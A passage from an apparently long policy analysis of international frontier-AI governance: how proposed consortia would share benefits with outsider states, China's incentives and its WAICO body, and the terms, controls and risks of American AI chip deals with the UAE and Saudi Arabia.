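These figures could change slightly. The draft gives members their benefits "in addition to" those of states in good standing, so the founders might also claim part of the 10%, which would lower India's total to about 0.92%. The draft also doesn't say who gets the share of a country that loses its standing. If the other recipients divided it, excluding China would raise India's total to 1.24%, and every recipient would gain when another was disqualified.

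India and France would give up a real option to train a frontier model, while Fiji, which was never going to train one, would give up nothing. Over time, more countries would be giving up a real option, because the project would have to lower the limit on training compute as training became more efficient. The equity on offer would nevertheless stay at 10%.

### Plans that reward members only

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a wider membership and no joint laboratory. Each member would regulate its own frontier developers to common safety standards. Members that gained most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members, and all members would work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-member countries.

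Most states willing to accept the whole package could join as members, even those with no AI industry. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help shape the agreement from the beginning and to choose what they receive. The options include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local experts, and cash. States that refused to join or broke the rules would lose access to frontier chips and software. This threat depends on the United States and its allies, which by O'Keefe's count contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

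O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows what arrangement would be fair. The proposal has no formula for who pays, and arms control bodies have often been short of money. The proposal also works best if private companies do most of the development, because governments may be lenient with their own military projects.

MAGIC would share benefits only among its signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, perhaps including a cure for cancer, which the consortium could give to one more country at almost no cost. They see access to these discoveries as an incentive to sign. But the consortium would save almost nothing by withholding a cure from patients in countries that had not signed, and few members would want to defend doing so. Later, if MAGIC built general-purpose systems that it considered safe, members would divide the economic gains equitably,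 though the proposal does not specify how.

The proposals cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent for restricting a technology, but it is a better precedent for winning over reluctant states. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 had a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create the fund. However, the substitute chemicals did much the same job as the old ones, whereas a government that wants its own frontier AI for security reasons would not regard a subscription to someone else's as a substitute.

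| Plan | What outsiders receive | What they must do | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Access to released models, trade, a promise about sovereignty and 10% of the equity between them | Obey the training limit and not attack members | No AI-related trade |
| O'Keefe | Nothing, but most states could join | Join, regulate frontier AI and control exports | No frontier chips or software |
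| Hausenloy and colleagues | Nothing, but all states could join | Sign and ban large training runs | No AI chips, designs or chipmaking equipment |
| Aschenbrenner | Peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise not to attack them | Give up their own projects and limit military uses | Not specified |
| Centre for Future Generations | Published weights of early models; partial membership for some | Nothing, unless they join | Nothing |

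Forethought proposes offering the states left out mainly money and remote access. According to GovAI, money gives recipients the most flexibility but is hard to organise and may leave them with no part in developing AI. Access is easier to arrange, though somebody has to prevent misuse. Sharing chips and other resources could slow progress at the frontier, which partly explains why the leading countries prefer to keep them.

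*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published at Oxford, combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Forethought's draft provides for sharing gains and containing dangerous capabilities, but its rule on chips works against transferring technology and skills. A partial remedy comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, which suggests treating datasets and models as public infrastructure, as India did with its digital payment system. A consortium could contribute older models that it judged safe to publish. Recipients could run these models on older chips, and nobody could later withdraw them.

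### China's choice

The most important outsider is China, which could build frontier AI anyway. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies and notes that China has shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. China is also building its own chip industry, and O'Keefe thinks that if it succeeds, the scheme would be seriously weakened without China as a member. Excluding China would therefore work best while it still depends on foreign chips, but that is also when the allies would feel least need to offer it good terms.

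As a non-founding member under Forethought's plan, China would get votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy frontier chips, which American export controls now restrict. But only the founders would host the project's data centres, control the shutdown switches and hold parts of the key to the model weights. As a founder, New Zealand would therefore have more protection against an American takeover than China would.

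Some invented numbers show how much China would need to gain from joining. Suppose China thinks it has a chance *p* of reaching AGI first, and that the winner takes all the gains. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *c* and a joint project with the smaller probability *d*. China's share of the project is *s*, and *q* is the chance that its partners keep their promises. Joining is better than racing if

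*q* × *s* × (1 − *d*) > *p* × (1 − *c*).

If *p* is 20%, *c* is 10% and *d* is 5%, racing is worth 18% of the total gains. China would get far less for good standing, only 0.97%, even if its partners were certain to deliver it. If the United States let China buy all 23% of the equity reserved for later members, joining would be worth 21.9%, but only 17.5% if China saw an 80% chance that its partners would keep their word.

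This is too pessimistic. It counts only profits as a gain, but people who use a technology often benefit more than its owners, and good standing includes access. It also treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If China's leaders thought the danger of a race was much higher than *c* = 10%, they might accept a small share, or even agree to stop without compensation if everyone else stopped too.

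States left out would still want protection, since no dividend would make up for being at the mercy of a rival with superintelligence. The most useful concessions would be part of the decryption key, access to a switch, and chip deliveries starting before AGI. Under the draft, a state in good standing would also have to prove that it has obeyed the limit, but would have no right to check what the project is building. Mutual inspection would be fairer, and the founders would give up less than by sharing the key. O'Keefe hopes that features built into chips could verify how people use them without revealing secrets, but does not know whether those features would withstand a well-funded government.

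*Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses two purposes for sharing, which are to draw states into a coalition on safety and to secure the American lead so that there is more time for safety work. If an offer served the second purpose, China would be asked to accept payment for staying behind.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, none of them a founder in MacAskill's plan.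 SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports a Chinese estimate that these members have nearly half of the world's population. But their populations add up to about 40%, and China accounts for more than two fifths of that.

Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no criteria for admission, according to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source development. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and companies and individuals may donate if the governing council approves. Members can leave with a year's notice.

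The council tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough among the original 29 members, but two thirds of the 20-member quorum is 13.3, so it would take 14 if everyone present voted. China would have one vote, the same as Dominica, whereas the United States would have 52% of the vote in "Intelsat for AGI". China's influence would come from hosting the organisation and supplying much of the technology.

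The World AI Cooperation Agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so.

WAICO offers less than the consortium plans, with no joint model or profits to share. The most concrete promise so far is President Xi's pledge of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places were split evenly among the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, call China's bid for leadership in AI governance more aspirational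 than impactful, but warn Europe against dismissing it. SESEC asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards.

But WAICO asks much less of its members, who do not have to stop training models or boycott anybody. A country could belong to it and be in good standing with a Western consortium, as long as the consortium tolerated the country's trade with China. If MacAskill's project declared China out of good standing and expected other countries to join the embargo, Brazil and Indonesia would have to choose between dividends from models they could not control and a supplier that publishes its models' weights.

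### Would a dominant consortium keep its promises?

States in good standing would give something up immediately and receive most of their reward later. Equity pays nothing until the project makes a profit, and by then the founders might not need anyone's cooperation. Under the draft, non-members would have no court to appeal to if the project stopped paying, and little to threaten it with.

Earlier promises to share are not very reassuring. O'Keefe concedes that many people in poorer countries think the benefit programmes of bodies such as the IAEA have fallen short. A closer parallel is COVAX, which rich countries backed in 2020 to share Covid vaccines. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half of that, largely because rich countries had bought most of the early supply and because India, a major producer, restricted exports during its own outbreak.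 These governments put their own citizens first when supplies ran short, though they had not set out to break a promise.

Recipient states and the consortium want opposite things from any guarantee. A recipient is safest with chips or weights on its own territory, where the consortium can't take them back. O'Keefe warns that the recipient could then break the agreement and keep them. The consortium would prefer to give remote access, which can be cut off at will, as the American government showed in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners.

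Cash avoids part of this problem if it is paid early and in instalments. The founders could pay each state a fixed sum for every year it obeyed the limit, starting when the treaty took effect. A state that left would keep the money it had received but would not have a powerful model. If the consortium cheated a state, that state would lose only one year's payment. The Montreal fund similarly paid countries while they were making the change. An independent trustee could also hold the 10% of equity so that the founders could not cancel it.

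A commitment is also easier to obtain before anyone knows who will win. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Such a promise costs a company little when it signs but may look very expensive once it has the profits, so a court or trustee must be able to enforce it.

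### A few countries deciding for everyone

The nine founding states MacAskill proposes contain about 9% of the world's people. Forethought's note concedes that this is unjust and says, "We aren't happy about this". It favours a coalition of democracies partly on the grounds that they are more likely than authoritarian states to engage in moral reflection, compromise and trade. Even if they are, democratic governments answer to their own voters, and COVAX showed how little that accountability can do for foreigners.

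Intelsat also began with a small group, but a country that stayed out could carry on as before. A ban on training, however, binds countries that never agreed to it, under threat of an embargo. Letting states in good standing vote with their 10% would not help much, since the United States could still reach two thirds without them until the project sold more shares. The treaty could instead require a majority of these states to approve any change in the training limit. They would then have a say in the rule they must obey, but the founders would still run the project.

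The plan lets anyone join later by buying equity. But a seat on the board, which takes just over 1% of the investment, would cost about $10 billion if the project raised $1 trillion, more than Fiji's annual GDP. Even if the project raised only $38 billion, the lower estimate for a leading training run in 2030, a seat would cost about $380 million. The Gulf states could afford a seat on their own. The African Union or the countries of South-East Asia might buy a share together, since the draft invites "economic areas" to become members. Thirteen Arab countries once shared a seat on Intelsat's committee in a similar way.

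## American AI infrastructure in the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could afford a board seat in MacAskill's consortium, but they have instead agreed to supply land, electricity and capital in return for conditional access to advanced American chips from the US government. Of the arrangements that governments have made, this comes closest to widening participation in American frontier AI.

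### The agreements of 2025

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a technology partnership and a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The first part, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

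Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the private company G42 (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

Saudi Arabia works through Humain, a state-backed AI company. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that when the Saudi crown prince visited Washington in November 2025, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt (MW) data centre with Humain, and Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. A few hours later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, the most advanced Nvidia chips then on sale. Humain's allowance was about 6% of the number it had planned to buy.

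It was still a lot of computing power. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each company could buy the equivalent of

35,000 × 2.5 ≈ 88,000 H100s.

A month earlier, the six G7 countries other than the United States had a total of 79,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, which probably missed some.

Power capacity gives a rough estimate of how many chips the full plans would involve. Humain's latest project with Nvidia has about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Stargate UAE could run about 320,000 chips and the whole campus 1.6 million. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, reported in *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* that the May 2025 agreement allowed the UAE 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If that is right, the quota would be enough to fill the campus in a little over three years.

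### What was running by late 2026

| Project | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | Under construction, with a new layout likely |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase | 1 GW | First 200 MW due before the end of the year |
| Humain and Musk's xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |
| Humain and Nvidia | 84 MW | First deployments planned for late 2026, larger ones from mid-2027 |
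| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Not given | Running since August |

The first chips under the agreement had reached the UAE by May 2026. Official figures for the capacity due in 2026 range from 200 MW in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) to 500 MW on the embassy's later web page. In late October, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the first 200 MW as still to come. Those 200 MW are 4% of the campus's capacity but could power about 65,000 chips, nearly six times as many as EFAI would have if the reported hours are right.

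In Saudi Arabia, systems with AMD chips were already serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also plans 84 MW of AI computing capacity with AMD's competitor Nvidia. More than half of that, 50 MW, is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

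Humain is also arranging grid connections for far more chips than it can yet install. In November 2026 it signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million will pay for chips using about 25 MW, while up to $373 million will pay for grid connections for as much as 1 GW. The new connections could supply up to 40 times as many chips as the loans cover. Whether Humain can get enough chips to use the remaining capacity depends largely on American export licences.

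### The conditions

American controls on AI chips depend on where a chip is going and who will use it. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, moved the UAE into A:5, a group of trusted countries. But the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence for AI chips unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list consists of UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, must apply for licences. Saudi Arabia was not moved into A:5, so the Saudi company Humain still needs licences too.

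American companies are also meant to use most of the campus. The 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The US government had preferred American operators from the beginning. Its first licences for the UAE in 2025 left out G42, according to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025).

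The security rules require data centres to check who their customers are. G42 has built a "Regulated Technology Environment" for its American chips and is testing a system that would let American partners see in real time who is using them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes cryptographic tracking of every job on the cluster. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, who welcomes the system but calls it voluntary. In March 2026 the US government promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This gives G42 a strong reason to adopt the system even though it is not required to.

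Cornwell and colleagues report that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. American rules also require a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is in Abu Dhabi.

Finally, the UAE has to invest in the United States. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions a commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The first phase of the campus will cost $30 billion. If the rest costs the same per gigawatt and the UAE matches all of it, the total will be

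5 × $30 billion × 2 = $300 billion,

half of it spent in the United States. The UAE has also promised $1.4 trillion of American investment over ten years, in AI and other industries. ESA's members pay into a common budget and expect contracts for their own firms, but here much of the work goes to firms in the country that grants access. The UAE gets computing capacity and whatever its investments earn.

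### Who can withdraw access

The US executive branch can on its own withdraw access to new chips. Under the July rule, the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, then decides which companies join the approved list. Export rules are exempt from the usual public consultation, so officials could shorten the list as quickly as they wrote it.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule's explanatory text says the two companies will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. It does not explain what becoming one would involve for a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls.

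Congress has less direct power because the executive issues the licences, but Hancock reports that lawmakers wanted to attach several chip-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. The Gulf states therefore have to worry about a shift in congressional opinion as well as a new president.

The United States could not easily take back chips already in Abu Dhabi. It could order American companies to stop serving customers there, as it made Anthropic cut off foreigners in June. The UAE could respond by cutting off the electricity or seizing the machines. But AI chips last about four years on average, and after either step the UAE would be unlikely to get the next generation. It could therefore seize a data centre only once, while the United States could threaten to withhold each new generation of chips.

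### War and a higher status

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Also in March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared facilities linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese news report. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map next to an air base that American aircraft use (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

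Unnamed officials and executives told Cornwell and colleagues that the UAE would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country. Some might be underground, and the most sensitive, such as military data centres, might be inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead roughly as planned, with more protection. Cornwell and colleagues could not establish whether the government had approved the new design, and G42 said construction was on schedule.

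Spreading computing power across many sites need not rule out large training runs, since Epoch AI's 23-site design covered a much larger area than the UAE. Concrete, air defences, and spare power and cooling would be the bigger cost. Consortium plans that place half of the computing power outside the United States would involve similar costs if the hosts were within range of an enemy's missiles.

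The war also brought the two governments closer. BIS gave the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July upgrade. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the upgrade with the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran. A political shock therefore did widen access to American AI hardware in 2026, but the shock was a war unrelated to AI safety.

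The UAE had joined Pax Silica on 14 January, before the war. Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative on economic security that covers AI, computing and critical minerals. Its other members include Singapore, Israel and five of the eight allies in MacAskill's plan: Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. The United States has thus brought together much of the chip supply chain without offering anyone shares or votes in an AI project. This weakens the hope that the allies would form their own coalition before negotiating with Washington.

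### The November rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could often rent one abroad. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the seller knows that they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number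 of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

With 750 of these chips running at 40% of peak performance, a Chinese customer could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 39 days, but a 10^27 FLOP run would take more than a century. The rule therefore allows modest commercial work but blocks frontier training, unless a developer can combine many small accounts without anyone noticing that they are linked.

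The rule counts linked data centres together, so the UAE could not multiply the allowance by splitting its campus into linked sites. It also applies when an operator changes a chip's use after importing it. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions. G42's place on the approved list does not exempt it, because the July rule makes clear that approval does not override restrictions on particular users and uses.

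The rule also restores the formal licence requirement for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. The Gulf states' customers and some of their income therefore depend on rules that American officials can change without those states' consent.

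### Capacity and income without a vote

The July rule, the BIS statement about it and the embassy's description of the partnership don't mention any Emirati vote over how American companies train, release or use their models, though the embassy would have every reason to advertise one. The Commerce Department's statement on Humain mentions only security and reporting requirements.

The UAE is nevertheless better off in some ways than a state in good standing would be under MacAskill's draft treaty:

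| | UAE in 2026 | State in good standing | Allied founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips | Licence-free for listed buyers | No right to buy | Right to buy |
| Data centres | On its territory, partly for American companies | No right to host the project's | Part of the half outside the US |
| Profits | From hosting and any shares it buys | Part of 10% of the equity | About 1.9% of the equity, if shared equally |
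| Say over models | None in the published terms | Unclear | Votes, and a larger say under the founder rule |
| Can the US end access alone? | Yes, for new chips | Possibly, without the founder rule | No, if the founder rule applies |

Equity might give the Gulf states some influence. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 to $30 billion. If the round valued the company at $1 trillion, an illustrative figure, the full $30 billion would buy 3%. That is well below Bostrom's 20% limit for one country, and even a 20% stake would not give a country a veto over models.

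On paper, the UAE would get much more for its money in a consortium. It has promised the United States $1.4 trillion, which is 140 times the $10 billion that a board seat might cost in MacAskill's plan. It presumably prefers the existing deal because it gets chips now and nobody is offering it a seat.

### A first stage or a longer American reach

A supporter of staged plans could see these deals as a first stage. According to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the Biden administration supported Microsoft's partnership with G42 in 2024 while tightening chip controls. The first licences in 2025 excluded G42, but it received a limited one that November and could import chips without a licence by July 2026. Each side committed more as it gained confidence in the other, much as Brundage recommends, and the matching investments gave both something to lose. The monitoring system could also help a consortium,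 whose members would need to verify how others use their chips.

The next stage might resemble Intelsat, whose members owned their ground stations, as G42 will own data centres, but also had shares and votes in the satellite system. The Gulf states could ask for something similar, such as a fixed notice period before the United States cuts off supplies or a right to inspect the models that run on their territory.

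But the existing terms better support the opposite reading, that the United States is extending its control abroad. They have so far widened access without sharing control. The United States decides who may receive chips in Abu Dhabi, which foreign customers a data centre may serve and when the permission ends. American partners could monitor G42's cluster, but the UAE could not do the same at OpenAI's data centres in Texas. The next deadline in the rule also encourages G42 to become an American company, which would bring it further under American law without giving the UAE any part in American decisions.

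### Security objections

The most common worry is that China will get the chips or be able to use them remotely. Gulf companies have traded with both China and the United States, and a customer that looks local may be working for someone else. Defenders can point to the customer checks, G42's tracking system and the American export control officer whom BIS keeps in the UAE. With these precautions, a large training run is harder to hide than a few stolen chips. But the tracking system is still a voluntary pilot, so it is too early to treat it as proof that China has no access.

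Model weights are harder to protect, because a data centre needs a copy of them to run a model. Even if an American company operates the machines, the UAE's government controls the territory and could get physical access. The November rule also formally removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights. American companies could reduce the risk by keeping their strongest models at home and serving the Gulf with weaker ones, but the UAE would then get less than it hoped for.

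A third objection is that the United States will depend on foreign data centres that Iran can attack or the host government can use as leverage. The matching investments reduce this dependence, since every new gigawatt in the UAE should help pay for more capacity in the United States. Some dependence would remain, because customers in Asia and Africa would still lose their nearest servers if the site closed.

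### Human-rights objections

Both governments are monarchies that punish dissent. The UAE arrested Ahmed Mansoor, its best-known human-rights activist, in 2017, a year after researchers found an attempt to put spyware on his phone. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Governments like these could use powerful AI to read intercepted messages or recognise faces on a scale that human police could not manage.

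The published conditions mainly concern China and offer little protection against such uses. The July rule lets the UAE's government, including its armed forces, import AI chips without a licence. It also gives approved buyers easier access to "crime control" goods, which the United States restricts partly to protect human rights abroad. According to the embassy, G42's tracking system checks that nobody who breaks American or Emirati law is using the cluster. Since Emirati law criminalises some criticism of the government, the system could in principle help exclude the government's critics.

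Supporters reply that refusing to sell would not make these governments less repressive and might lead them to buy Chinese systems with no conditions attached. American companies at least have reputations to protect, and the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 sets standards for responsible AI as well as security. Their argument is stronger if China can supply enough good chips, which is uncertain while its own developers are short of them. It also doesn't explain why the conditions barely address surveillance, when the United States could demand so much about China.

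The same problem would arise if the Gulf states joined a consortium. The founding members in MacAskill's proposal would all be democracies, but other countries could buy shares and votes later. The founders could make limits on surveillance a condition of membership, as the Centre for Future Generations suggests for human rights in general. They would be most likely to get such limits before they came to rely on Gulf money and electricity.
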